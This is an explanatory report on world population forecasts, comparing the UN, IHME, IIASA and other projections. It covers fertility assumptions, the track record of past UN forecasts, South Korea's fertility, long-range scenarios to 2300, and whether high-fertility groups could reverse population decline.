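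MoneyWeek's *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy* attributes the gap between IHME's and the UN's projections mainly to different assumptions about how fast fertility falls in sub-Saharan Africa and what happens to fertility once it drops below 2.1 children per woman. The second assumption can make a large difference, as in India, where IHME projects 1.09 billion people in 2100 and the UN about 1.5 billion. Although IHME's world total is lower, its forecast for China is higher, at 732 million against the UN's 639 million. IHME's data ended in 2017, before much of the recent fall in Chinese births.

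The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, works with demographers at the Wittgenstein Centre in the city. Its researchers rely on expert judgement about future fertility and divide the population by education as well as by age and sex. More educated women usually have fewer children, so average fertility can fall because more girls stay in school. Suppose women with little schooling have five children and women with secondary schooling have three. If the share with secondary schooling rises from half to 80%, the average falls from 4.0 to 3.4, although fertility within each group is unchanged.

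IIASA's central forecast is the "middle of the road" case among the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five scenarios that climate researchers also use. In the essay *Birth dearth or baby boom*, the American policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. reports that the latest version peaks at 10.13 billion people in 2080 and falls to 9.88 billion by 2100. The original version, from 2013, projected 8.9 billion for 2100. The UN has lowered its own forecast, and the two are now close.

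Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect far fewer people than either. They forecast a peak of about nine billion around 2056, almost three decades earlier than the UN's and 1.3 billion lower. Their forecast differs from the UN's in its starting point and its long-run fertility.

These projections start from fewer births than the UN's. bne IntelliNews reports that in 37 countries with recent data, parents had about 1.65 million fewer babies than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Those countries account for about 13% of the world's births, so the measured shortfall lowers the world total by little more than 1%. If UN figures were 9.3% too high everywhere, world fertility would already be about 2.0 births per woman instead of 2.25. The available counts cannot establish that, because records are poorest where births are most numerous.

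The long-run forecast is for a small rebound in fertility as women stop postponing births, and not much more unless society changes a great deal. The best guess is that fertility will stay near 1.0 births per woman in East Asia, settle around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps hold near 1.5 in northern Europe. Only very religious societies would keep it as high as 1.8. These figures are judgements, and nobody has seen fertility this low before.

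| Forecast | Peak year | Peak size (billions) | Population in 2100 (billions) | Children per woman in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN medium variant, 2024 | 2084 | 10.3 | 10.2 | About 1.8 |
| IIASA middle scenario, 2024 | 2080 | 10.1 | 9.9 | – |
| IHME, 2020 | 2064 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 1.66 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | About 2056 | About 9 | – | 1.0 to 1.8, depending on the region |
| UN low variant, 2024 | About 2055 | About 9 | 7.0 | About 1.3 |

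The UN's world fertility rate of about 1.8 children per woman in 2100 is an estimate based on its averages for groups of countries, and the low variant is half a child lower. IHME's central forecast of 8.8 billion people in 2100 lies just outside the UN's 95% interval. IHME's interval, from 6.8 to 11.8 billion, is about twice as wide. The wider interval seems more realistic because central forecasts from four teams of specialists differ by more than the UN's interval allows.

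### What half a child does

The UN's low variant shows how much projected population depends on fertility. It assumes the same death rates and migration as the medium variant, but women have on average 0.25 fewer children in 2024–28, 0.4 fewer in 2029–33 and 0.5 fewer from 2034. It projects 7.0 billion people in 2100, 31% fewer than the medium variant's 10.2 billion.

The effect is so large because it compounds. Around the 2030s, a fertility rate half a child lower, at about 1.6 instead of 2.1, means 24% fewer births than in the medium variant. From the 2060s, the women having children come from those smaller generations and also have fewer children each, so births are roughly 45% lower. By the 2090s, when a third generation is having children, births are about 60% lower. The total population falls by less than births do because many of the people alive in 2100 were born in the earlier, larger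 generations.

A population with a fertility rate of 1.3 children per woman eventually halves about every 43 years, compared with about every 135 years at 1.8.

The UN publishes the low variant to show how sensitive its results are to fertility, and does not attach a probability to it. The variant's population of 7.0 billion in 2100 is far below the UN's 95% interval, because the simulations hardly ever have fertility half a child lower in every country for the rest of the century. Fertility is usually lower than expected in some countries and higher in others. Yet according to Pielke (2025), in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think*, Fernández-Villaverde considers a peak around 2055, as in the low variant, more likely than the UN's central projection. He therefore disagrees with the UN about the model itself, not just about which of its simulations will prove right.

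### Should forecasters assume a recovery?

Forecasters disagree most sharply over whether fertility will partly recover in countries where it is already low. The UN cautiously expects that it will. In the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked, it projects a gradual rise to an average of 1.4 children per woman by 2100, with a 95% range of 1.2 to 1.8, which is still well below the replacement level of 2.1. For China and South Korea, it puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1% or less.

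The UN gives two reasons why fertility may rise in low-fertility countries. First, in the 39 countries and areas that inform its model, fertility has risen after falling below two births per woman. Second, women in several low-fertility countries have fewer children than they had expected to have. If childcare becomes cheaper and women gain more equality, more couples should be able to have the children they want.

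Fernández-Villaverde says the fertility rebound assumed by the UN "does not make a lot of sense". His example is South Korea, where the UN projects a steady climb after decades of mostly falling fertility. He and Norrick do expect a small rebound, so their disagreement with the UN is over how far yearly fertility rates will rise and whether families will become larger.

The 39 countries are weaker evidence than they seem. The UN selected them because their fertility had risen, so they are not evidence of how often low fertility recovers. Countries where fertility kept falling are left out of the estimate of the long-run level. The test also uses yearly rates, which can rise only because women change when they have children. Geruso and Spears found no case of completed fertility returning to replacement after it had fallen low. A rise may also be temporary, as in China, which is among the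 39 but now has a fertility rate of about 1.0.

The argument from unmet wishes is plausible, but there is no sign yet that greater equality brings large families back. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to stay near 1.5 children per woman even in northern Europe, where family life is more equal than in most places. That is close to the UN's average of 1.4 for countries whose populations have peaked. Greater equality could therefore support the modest recovery the UN assumes in those countries without bringing fertility near replacement.

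The assumed recovery in these countries has little effect on the world total. If fertility stayed at its 2023 level in every country, the average for the 63 countries and areas would be a quarter of a child per woman lower in 2100 than in the medium variant. In that variant, they have about 1.2 billion people in 2100. The fertility gap opens slowly, so this illustration assumes that it reduces their combined population by 10%. The world would then have about 120 million fewer people, which is little more than 1% of the total and far less than the difference between the UN's projections and those of its critics.

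Much more depends on how low fertility goes in countries where it is still falling. The UN projects that the 126 countries and areas whose populations it expects to grow until at least 2054, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria, will average 1.89 children per woman in 2100, with a 95% interval of 1.77 to 2.47. This implies only about a one-in-forty chance that the average will be below 1.77, which looks overconfident when Brazil, Iran and Colombia are already well below that level. Critics who reject the projected recovery in South Korea would have a stronger case if they applied the same doubts to India and, later, to Africa.

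### Why Africa's pace drives the total

In the UN's medium variant, the world's population passes ten billion in 2061, according to *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026), and stays within about 3% of that number until 2100. This near-plateau combines rapid growth in some countries with steep decline in others.

| UN medium variant | Countries and areas | 2024 (billions) | 2054 (billions) | 2100 (billions) |
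|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked by 2024 | 63 | 2.27 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| Peaking between 2025 and 2054 | 48 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Growing through 2054 | 126 | 5.04 | 6.97 | 8.30 |
| World | 237 | 8.13 | 9.80 | 10.19 |

Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for all the projected net growth. The UN expects the region's population to rise from about 1.2 billion in 2024 to 2.2 billion in 2054 and 3.3 billion in 2100. It expects the population of the rest of the world to grow, then fall back to about its 2024 level of 6.9 billion by 2100.

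The region is also the largest source of uncertainty. The UN's 95% interval for its population in 2100 runs from 2.7 to 4.5 billion, a range of 1.8 billion people, compared with 2.4 billion for the whole world. The upper end of the African interval is 1.2 billion above the central figure, while the lower end is 0.6 billion below it. A stall in the fertility decline would add more people than an equally unlikely acceleration would remove.

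The pace has such a large effect because the region's population is so young. Every year that fertility stays high adds another large group of future parents. In Africa as a whole, fertility has fallen from almost seven children per woman in the 1970s to almost four now. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports that the UN expects it to fall below three by 2050 and approach two by 2100.

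A simplified calculation compares a slow decline with a fast one. It assumes that fertility falls steadily from four to two children per woman, replacement is 2.2 and a generation lasts 30 years. The table shows the size of later generations, with the one born between 1994 and 2024 set at 100.

| Time for fertility to fall from four to two | Born 2024–54 | Born 2054–84 |
|---|---|---|
| 76 years | 164 | 210 |
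| 38 years | 146 | 136 |

If fertility falls to the same final rate in half the time, the first generation is 11% smaller and the second is 35% smaller. Forecasters who agree on where African fertility will settle can therefore still disagree about future population by hundreds of millions of people.

The age at which women have children also affects population size. The UN calculates that if no girl under 18 gave birth from 2024 onward, sub-Saharan Africa would have 85 million fewer people in 2054 and 292 million fewer in 2100. The difference grows because some of these births would be avoided altogether, not just postponed, and because longer gaps between generations slow population growth. The UN and IHME agree that more secondary schooling for girls and wider use of contraception would also speed up the decline.

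Evidence about how quickly fertility is falling in Africa is mixed. The UN lowered its world forecast partly because fertility had fallen slightly faster than it expected in Kenya, Niger, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia, but fertility has fallen more slowly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ethiopia. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner's research suggests a faster decline, because countries that started the transition later have gone through it more quickly. The UN bases its forecasts for countries early in their decline on the experience of all the others, including many that started long ago, so it could be underestimating the pace of decline in Africa. But most of the fast declines took place in Asia and Latin America, where schooling and incomes often rose more quickly than they have in much of Africa.

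## How past population forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but the United Nations has published population forecasts since 1951, and the older ones can be compared with actual populations.

### World totals

In 1958 the UN forecast that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review of forecasting methods by the US National Research Council, uses an estimate of 6.06 billion for that year, which makes the forecast 3.6% too high. All the UN's forecasts for 2000 made from 1958 onward were too high, by 2.8% on average. The worst, from 1968, was 7% too high.

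A later check, Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023), found that most forecasts since 1968 were within 1% to 2% of current estimates and none was off by more than 5%. The two checks differ partly because the UN has since raised its estimate of the population in 2000. UN yearbooks also revised the 1950 figure 17 times between 1951 and 1996.

The UN's earliest forecasts were less accurate. The first two started with too few people and assumed too little growth, according to Keilman's *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (1998). This was partly because the UN had underestimated China's population by about 100 million, an error discovered only after China's 1953 census.

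The 1958 forecast came close partly by luck. The next table uses Keilman's figures for the forecast's errors, in births or deaths per 100 people a year. The error in natural growth is the error in births minus the error in deaths.

| Period | Error in births | Error in deaths | Error in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–55 | +0.16 | +0.52 | −0.36 |
| 1965–70 | +0.32 | +0.76 | −0.44 |
| 1985–90 | +1.01 | +0.77 | +0.24 |

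UN demographers expected far too many births and far too many deaths. Their growth forecasts were too low at first and too high later, so their forecasts of total population stayed close to the actual population for decades. A small error in the total is therefore weak evidence that forecasters understood fertility.

### Countries and age groups

Forecasts for single countries have been much less accurate than forecasts for the world. The National Research Council found that they were off by an average of 4.8% five years ahead and 17% thirty years ahead, counting errors in either direction. Many of these errors offset each other in the world total. If two countries each have 100 million people, and the forecast is 20 million too high for one and 15 million too low for the other, the average error is 17.5%, but the forecast for their combined population is only 2.5% too high.

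Migration is another reason for the difference. It cancels out for the world as a whole, but forecasters correctly predicted whether a country would gain or lose people through migration in only 60% of cases. Twenty-year forecasts were also less accurate for smaller countries, with average errors of 19% for countries with under a million people and 4% for those with 100 million or more, where forecasters take more care.

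Some forecasts started from a badly wrong count. Bhutan reported about a million inhabitants when it joined the UN in the early 1970s. Buettner (2020), a former UN demographer, recounts that after a 2005 census the UN cut its figure for 1970 to 297,000. Errors in the starting population account for at least 60% of the bias in five-year forecasts but only about 10% in thirty-year ones, because mistakes about births, deaths and migration build up over time.

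Errors are largest for the very young and the very old. Fifteen-year forecasts for Europe and Northern America had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 and over, because births fell and lives lengthened more than forecasters expected. These errors partly cancel in the total population but compound in measures of ageing, so there were 27% more people aged 80 and over per child under five than forecast. For people between about 15 and 64, the errors for major regions were at most 2%.

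### Why 2100 is harder than 2050

Most of the people who will be alive in 2050 have already been born. The UN's figures imply about 134 million births a year. At that rate, people born between now and 2050 will make up about a third of the 9.7 billion people the UN expects by then. For people already born, forecasters need to estimate only how many will survive.

Most people alive in 2100 will be the children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren of people alive today. Anyone alive now who lives that long will be at least 73. If births were constant and everyone lived to 82, about the life expectancy the UN projects for the end of the century, only about one in ten people in 2100 would already have been born. Errors in forecast fertility compound over generations, so overestimating it by a constant 10% makes the third generation 33% too large.

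Published records of forecast errors mostly cover forecasts of 40 years or less, so they only partly show how errors compound over time. The average error in country forecasts rose by about 2.5 percentage points for every extra five years. Extending that trend to 75 years gives an error of about 40%, though no one has tested a forecast that long.

### The forecast for 2100, revision by revision

Successive UN forecasts for the same year show how much the experts' own view has moved.

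| Year of forecast | World population in 2100 | Chance of a peak before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About 9 billion | – |
| 2010 | About 10 billion | – |
| 2013 | 10.9 billion | About 30% |
| 2015 | 11.2 billion | – |
| 2019 | 10.9 billion, still growing | 27% |
| 2022 | Just past a peak of 10.4 billion | – |
| 2024 | 10.2 billion | 80% |

The UN's population forecast rose by about two billion in eleven years and then fell by one billion in nine. *Population projections*, written after the 2015 forecast, reported that each UN forecast since 2002 had been higher than the last and criticized the fact that nobody was asking how much higher the forecasts might go. The UN lowered its forecast soon afterwards.

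The United Nations (2024) attributes the drop of 700 million, or 6%, in its projection since 2013 to several causes, including lower fertility in some of the largest countries, especially China. Between 2022 and 2024, the UN lowered its projections for Asia, Africa and Latin America but raised those for Europe and North America, according to Our World in Data.

The estimated chance of a peak this century changed far more than the population forecast did, and nearly all of the change came after 2019. Projected population is almost flat in the last decades of the century, so a slightly lower forecast can turn slow growth into slow decline. The earlier estimate of 27% may have been sound even though the figure later rose to 80%. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, up to about a third of events first given a 27% chance can later reach 80% (0.27 / 0.80).

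### South Korea's missing recovery

South Korea is the best-known case of forecasters repeatedly expecting a recovery in fertility that did not come. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), Ciganda, Morini and colleagues gave the UN's fertility model only the data available up to 2006, when South Korean women were having fewer than 1.2 children on average. The model predicted a rise over the next fifteen years, but fertility fell below one child per woman. The model also wrongly predicted rises for Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, as did two alternative models the researchers built. In all four places, people married later or not at all, and few had children outside marriage. By 2022, South Korea was following the UN's most pessimistic projections, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Demographic Trends Continue to Decline* (2022).

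South Korea's own statisticians also had trouble predicting when fertility would stop falling. The Japan Times (2023) reports that in 2021 they expected fertility to reach a low of 0.70 in 2024 and then rise. Two years later they forecast a deeper low of 0.65 in 2025.

| Year | Fertility | Official forecast of the low point |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.78 | – |
| 2023 | 0.72 | – |
| 2024 | 0.75 | 0.70 (forecast in 2021) |
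| 2025 | 0.80 | 0.65 (forecast in 2023) |

South Korea's fertility rate reached its low of 0.72 in 2023, so the older forecast was nearly right. The statisticians replaced it with a more pessimistic one just as the decline was ending. Fertility rose to 0.80 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), and to 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026. The 2023 forecast had fertility recovering only to 1.08 by 2072, as The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries* reports, but in three years the rate has risen halfway from its low to that level.

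This recovery is evidence against critics who dismissed any South Korean rebound, but it does not yet show that the UN was right. *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the government credits more marriages, friendlier attitudes toward having children and a larger population in their thirties. Having more people in their thirties raises the number of births, but not necessarily the number per woman. Marriages in September 2026 were 11.7% lower than a year earlier, which could mean fewer births later, although the Chuseok holiday fell in that month and may have delayed registrations. The accuracy of the UN's long-range forecast depends on whether the recovery lasts for decades. Even with a rebound, the UN projects that South Korea's population will fall from 52 million to 22 million by 2100, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea's population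 is set to shrink*.

### Have the intervals covered the outcomes?

If 80% prediction intervals are sound, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside them. The UN began issuing official intervals for all countries only in 2014, so there has been little time to check them. Researchers instead run the UN's model on old data and compare its intervals with what happened next.

Ciganda and colleagues compared fifteen-year fertility forecasts starting from 1995, 2000 and 2006 with actual outcomes in 144 countries and territories. Overall, the shares of outcomes that fell within the 80% and 95% intervals were close to 80% and 95%. However, the errors varied with the level of fertility at the start of the forecast.

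- **Below 1.5 children per woman:** the central forecasts were too high by 0.08 on average, and by 0.12 in the last five years.
- **From 1.5 to 2.1:** the 80% intervals covered only about 63% of outcomes in the last five years. Over the whole period, nearly 20% of outcomes fell below the interval, twice the expected share.
- **At 2.1 or above:** coverage was about right at long range, but the central forecasts were too low by 0.09.

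The model is therefore overconfident for countries that have recently finished the transition to small families. Before 2014, the UN showed uncertainty by adding and subtracting half a child per woman from its fertility forecast for every country. Buettner notes that the newer intervals are much narrower than this where fertility is low. He finds this plausible because fertility should change less once the transition is over, but in countries with fertility between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman, it changed more than the model allowed.

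Forecast intervals can also be too narrow when they ignore errors in past data. In tests reported in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018), the 80% intervals covered 74.0% of outcomes when the model treated past fertility figures as exact, and 79.6% when it allowed for errors in them. The UN now allows for these errors.

*Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016) used data up to 2010 to forecast total population over the next five years in countries where AIDS had made death rates hard to predict. The 80% intervals were wide enough to include the actual population of every country except Swaziland. However, five years is too short for errors in fertility forecasts to matter much.

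None of these tests checks the interval for world population in 2100, which runs from 9.0 to 11.4 billion. The UN's revisions suggest that this interval is too narrow. The UN's central forecast for 2100 has ranged over about two billion people since 2004, nearly the full width of the interval, and most of the century is still to come. Some of that movement came from changes in method, but the interval does not allow for future changes in method.

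### Will forecasts stay too high?

The UN has revised its population forecasts both up and down, so the fact that recent forecasts were too high for many countries does not show that current ones are too. Buettner shows that the UN's 1998 and 2002 forecasts for 2050 were up to 8% lower than its 2019 forecast. The UN's forecast for 2100 has fallen since 2015, but by less than it had risen before that.

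Forecasters have also underestimated fertility. In the 1930s, many Western demographers expected their countries' populations to stagnate or shrink, but the baby boom followed. Keilman finds that UN forecasts starting from 1980 assumed too few births worldwide, and that birth rates in both China and India were higher than expected. In sub-Saharan Africa, the National Research Council found that long-range fertility forecasts were somewhat too low because forecasters had expected births to decline faster. They also overestimated life expectancy there, by almost five years in twenty-year forecasts, which offset part of the resulting error in population totals.

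A better reason to expect forecasts to be too high is a weakness in the UN's model. In the historical tests, fertility tended to rise when it was below about 1.5 children per woman and fall when it was above that. The UN's model set this threshold at 1.66, so it predicted stability or recovery in some countries where fertility was still falling. Many recoveries were also short-lived. Fertility had dropped below 1.5 by 2006 in 55 countries and territories. It later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but has since fallen back below 1.5 in 32 of those 40.

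Correcting this weakness makes only a modest difference at first. Ciganda and colleagues trained a neural network on past fertility in 230 countries and territories, without assuming that fertility would recover. For the 130 they compared, the network projects average fertility of 1.76 in 2038, against the UN's 1.81. It puts 58 of them below 1.5, while the UN puts 42 there. The gap could matter more later in the century, as India and other large countries spend longer at the fertility levels where the UN's projections have been too high. In countries where fertility is still high, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the same tests suggest the opposite risk, that births will fall more slowly than the UN expects.

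## Scenarios beyond 2100

In the UN's central projection, the world population is 10.2 billion in 2100 and falling slowly. About seven more generations will follow by 2300, and nobody knows how many children they will want. Most demographers who look this far ahead therefore calculate scenarios rather than make forecasts. They choose a fertility rate, assume that the world eventually settles at it, and calculate the resulting population.

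Population scenarios beyond 2100 depend on the fertility rates they assume. Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013), in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, calculate that the world would have about 0.9 billion people in 2300 if fertility settled at 1.5 children per woman. They don't estimate how likely that is, because they think too little is known about living conditions and technology after 2100. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, also give no confidence intervals, which they say would convey false precision.

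The United Nations' *World Population to 2300* (2004) included a scenario in which fertility in every country stayed at its level of the time. World population reached 134 trillion in 2300 under this scenario, according to a summary in the Inter-American Dialogue's *World Population to 2300*. The arithmetic in such a scenario can be correct even though the outcome is impossible, and the result shows only that those birth rates could not last.

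Scenarios are more useful for showing which assumptions matter and what a forecast requires than for predicting the population. For example, the population can level off at about ten billion after the peak only if fertility stays very close to two children per woman for centuries.

### Five projections to 2300

The medium scenario in the UN's 2004 projections assumes that fertility settles at around two children per woman. That is almost exactly the replacement rate, so the population stabilizes, with about nine billion people in 2300. Alternative scenarios with long-run rates of about 1.85 and 2.35 gave 2.3 billion and 36.4 billion people.

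Basten and colleagues objected that this range was too narrow, because Europe had already spent 30 years below 1.85 children per woman, the lowest rate the UN considered. They divided the world into 13 regions and tested eight long-run fertility rates, from 0.75 to 2.50. In their scenarios, fertility reaches the chosen rate by 2030 in regions where it was already low and by 2050 elsewhere, then stays there.

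*Probabilistic population forecasting* (Raftery and Ševčíková, 2023) attaches probabilities to population forecasts up to 2300. Economists need forecasts that far ahead to estimate the long-term damage from carbon emissions, so the two statisticians extended the UN's simulations and asked experts to review the assumptions. *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, an account of the work by the campaign group Population Connection, reports a median of 10.4 billion people in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300, with a range of about 2 to 26 billion for 2300.

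These probabilities depend partly on judgement. The experts thought a lower limit of 1.66 for world fertility was too high, because many countries are already below it. Raftery and Ševčíková assumed that the world rate would never drop below 1.2 or stay near that level for long, since people would act before humanity was on a path to extinction. This assumption may be right, but there is no past case of worldwide depopulation to test it against. The forecast also starts from 11.1 billion people in 2100, almost a billion more than the UN now projects, so an updated version would probably give a lower median for 2300.

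Spears and colleagues follow the UN's 2022 projection until 2100. They then assume that each country's birth rate moves by 3% every five years until it reaches a common long-run level. If that level is 1.2 children per woman, roughly East Asia's rate in the early 2020s, the world population falls below one billion in 2340 and halves again by 2380. At 1.4, it falls below one billion in 2370.

In the most recent projections, Samir KC extends the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) from 2100 to 2300. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) explains that researchers already study sea-level rise and long-lived infrastructure well beyond 2100 and need population figures for the same period. KC divides the people of 200 countries and territories by age, sex and six levels of education. Within each scenario, all countries and education groups gradually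 move toward the same fertility rate. KC omits SSP4, one of the five pathways, because the lasting inequality it describes is inconsistent with this assumption.

In the central scenario (SSP2) of KC (2026), *Humanity after the peak*, long-run fertility is 1.75 children per woman. The world population falls only slightly before 2100, then by 58% over the next two centuries, to about 4.2 billion. The populations of 23 countries, which hold 28% of the world's people in 2100, peak after that year. The other scenarios end with about one billion people (SSP1 and SSP5) or more than 15 billion (SSP3, in which fertility stays high). KC points out that even the lowest "are not extinction scenarios".

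| Projection | Method | Long-run children per woman | World population in 2300 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2004 | Scenarios | 1.85, 2.0 or 2.35 | 2.3, 9 or 36.4 |
| Basten and colleagues, 2013 | Scenarios | 0.75 to 2.50 | Almost none to 77 |
| Raftery and Ševčíková, 2023 | Simulations and expert review | Varies, but at least 1.2 | Median 7.5, range about 2 to 26 |
| Spears and colleagues, 2024 | Scenarios | 1.2 or 1.4 | Over 1, falling below 1 in 2340 or 2370 |
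| KC, 2026 | Scenarios | 1.75 in the central scenario | 4.2, with others from about 1 to over 15 |

KC's central scenario departs from current trends by assuming a long-run fertility rate of 1.75. Fertility is already well below that in China and the United States, so it would have to rise in both. The Wittgenstein Centre has used the same rate for low-fertility countries, according to IHME's 2020 forecast, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*. KC also includes a variant with a long-run rate of 1.5, which would require less of a recovery.

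### Why the range is so wide

Small differences in fertility compound with each generation. If mothers are about 28 on average when they give birth, 200 years is about seven generations, and

population in 2300 ≈ population in 2100 × (*F*/*R*)<sup>7</sup>

where *F* is the long-run fertility rate and *R* is replacement fertility, about 2.05 when almost every girl survives to adulthood. With *F* at 1.75, the formula leaves 33% of the population of 2100. The full projections leave somewhat more, 37% for Basten and colleagues and 42% for KC, partly because people live longer in them.

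If fertility is 10% lower for seven generations, the population ends up less than half as large (0.9<sup>7</sup> = 0.48). Basten and colleagues' results show the same compounding. The next table gives world population in billions if life expectancy rises to 100.

| Long-run children per woman | 2100 | 2200 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.75 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 2.00 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
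| 2.25 | 12.6 | 20.1 | 29.3 |

The highest population in the table is less than twice the lowest in 2100 but 34 times the lowest in 2300. In KC's scenarios, the ratio of highest to lowest grows from 1.6 in 2100 to 16 in 2300. By the formula, if fertility is only about 40% higher in one scenario than in another, the ratio of their populations grows tenfold in 200 years.

Longer lives affect population size much less than fertility does, because most of the added years come after the childbearing ages. With fertility at 1.75, raising the limit on life expectancy from 90 to 100 years increases the population in 2300 from 2.7 to 3.2 billion.

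The date when fertility reaches its long-run level strongly affects how soon the population shrinks. With a long-run rate of 1.25, Basten and colleagues project that the world population will fall to one billion by about 2210, some 130 years earlier than Spears and colleagues project with a slightly lower rate. Basten and colleagues assume that fertility reaches its long-run level by 2050, while Spears and colleagues assume that it only starts moving toward that level in 2100. The path fertility takes to its long-run level can also affect population size. The UN's low scenario ends with 2.3 billion people at a fertility rate of 1.85, but interpolating between the results of Basten and colleagues gives about five billion at that rate. The two projections presumably use different fertility and death rates along the way.

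### What it takes to stabilize

A shrinking population becomes stable only if fertility returns to replacement level and stays there. A partial recovery, say from 1.2 to 1.7 children per woman, slows the decline but doesn't end it. Spears and colleagues calculate that without a full recovery, only about 26 billion more people would ever be born, compared with 120 billion so far. They caution that their method can't predict what would happen once the population became very small.

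The scenarios also include a return to replacement fertility, after which annual births would stay at roughly the level they had fallen to. With the assumed life expectancy of 100 years, 80 million births a year would support eight billion people, and 30 million would support three billion. The return to replacement would not make up for the births lost before it.

The final size therefore depends on when the recovery starts. If it starts in 2125, the population stabilizes at about eight billion, almost regardless of how low fertility had been. If it starts in 2175, the population could stabilize at only two to four billion, depending on how far fertility had fallen. When fertility is 1.66 before the recovery, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7% smaller. A 30-year delay makes it 19% smaller, and at that rate a century's delay would halve it.

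The population would return to its earlier size only if fertility rose above replacement. By the generation formula, a population of four billion would need about 2.5 children per woman to double in a century. Fertility would then have to fall back to replacement for growth to stop.

Surveys of the family size people want offer some clues about whether fertility will return to replacement. In a 2011 survey of European Union countries, 57% of people said that two children was the ideal number for a family. If couples could act on that ideal, fertility might rise toward two. But Basten and colleagues argue that the ideal can shrink. In a 2008 survey in Shanghai, registered residents wanted 1.07 children on average, although most couples were allowed to have two. A government body ran the survey, so some people may have given the answer they thought officials wanted. Research from the 1980s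 found that anonymous answers in China were up to half a child higher, but adding half a child to the Shanghai average still leaves it well below two.

Shanghai fits the idea of a low-fertility trap, in which people who grow up among small families come to want small families themselves. But the city spent decades under strict birth limits, so its experience may not apply elsewhere. Raftery and Ševčíková estimate a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250, and the same chance for 2300.

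Age structure depends on long-run fertility but not on when a recovery starts. Spears and colleagues find that if world fertility settled at 1.2, the world would eventually have 150 people aged 65 and over for every 100 of working age, about three times Japan's ratio in 2019. The ratio is this high partly because they assume that people live to 100 but still stop working at 65. Later retirement would lower it considerably. Once a population had stabilized at replacement fertility, its ratio would be the same whether it had two billion people or eight billion.

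### Would large families end the decline?

Some researchers argue that low fertility will end by itself. People from large families tend to have more children than average. If some groups keep having large families while others shrink, the high-fertility groups make up a growing share of each generation and should eventually raise average fertility above replacement.

Collins and Page (2019) developed this argument with a model in which each generation's fertility depends only on that of the one before. Kolk and colleagues (2014) modelled a population with high-fertility and low-fertility types. The high-fertility type took over, but they added that low fertility could persist if new low-fertility ways of life kept emerging. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar case for insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have large families and limit contact with the surrounding culture.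 Over such long periods, compounding makes even tiny groups important. A group of one million that doubled every 25 years would reach a billion after 250 years.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that a high birth rate is not enough, because some children leave the group or choose smaller families than their parents did. Ignoring converts, a group grows only if

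*p* × *F* > 1

where *p* is the share of children who keep their parents' way of life and *F* is the number of children per couple divided by two. With four children per couple, *F* is 2, so more than half the children must stay. If two of the four stay, they only replace their parents. If three stay, the group grows by half in each generation. A group with three children per couple must keep more than two-thirds of them, and one with six must keep more than a third.

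Suppose that 5% of people belong to a group that has four children per couple, while everyone else, including those who leave the group, has 1.5. Nobody joins the group, and replacement is two children per couple. The table shows the size of each generation, with the starting generation set at 100.

| Generations later | All children stay | 75% stay | 40% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73 | 70 | 66 |
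| 4 | 110 | 71 | 43 |
| 6 | 337 | 111 | 28 |

When couples in the group have four children each and 40% of those children stay, the group shrinks by a fifth in each generation. The population keeps falling even though people raised in the group have more children, on average, than people raised outside it. A correlation between the fertility of parents and children therefore does not by itself show that population growth will return.

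Converts make it easier for a group to grow, but the whole population may still shrink. In an example from Arenberg and colleagues, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and low-fertility women have 0.33. The high-fertility group keeps 80% of its own daughters and attracts 25% of the other group's, but the total population still shrinks in the long run by about 1.3% per generation.

Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that today's high-fertility groups will stay that way. Using surveys from 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for 60% of the world's births, they compared how many children women born between 1950 and 1989 had had by age 30. The number fell in all but two countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town or a village. In the United States, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer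 children over their lifetimes than women born in the 1940s, and the drop was similar among religious and non-religious women. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

This is good evidence against the idea that religious people in general will reverse the decline, since their families are getting smaller and religion is losing members. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's argument, because such broad categories hide small, insular groups that may differ greatly from the average believer. According to Arenberg and colleagues, Collins and Page's model implies that average fertility always rises after the demographic transition, but in rich countries it has fallen over the past half-century.

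Arenberg and colleagues accept that a group whose members have enough children and rarely leave could bring back population growth. The group would have to keep its birth rate high and its departures low for many generations, which may become harder as it grows and its members rely more on outside jobs and schools. KC's scenarios and those of Spears and colleagues leave out this possibility because every country in them reaches the same fertility rate.

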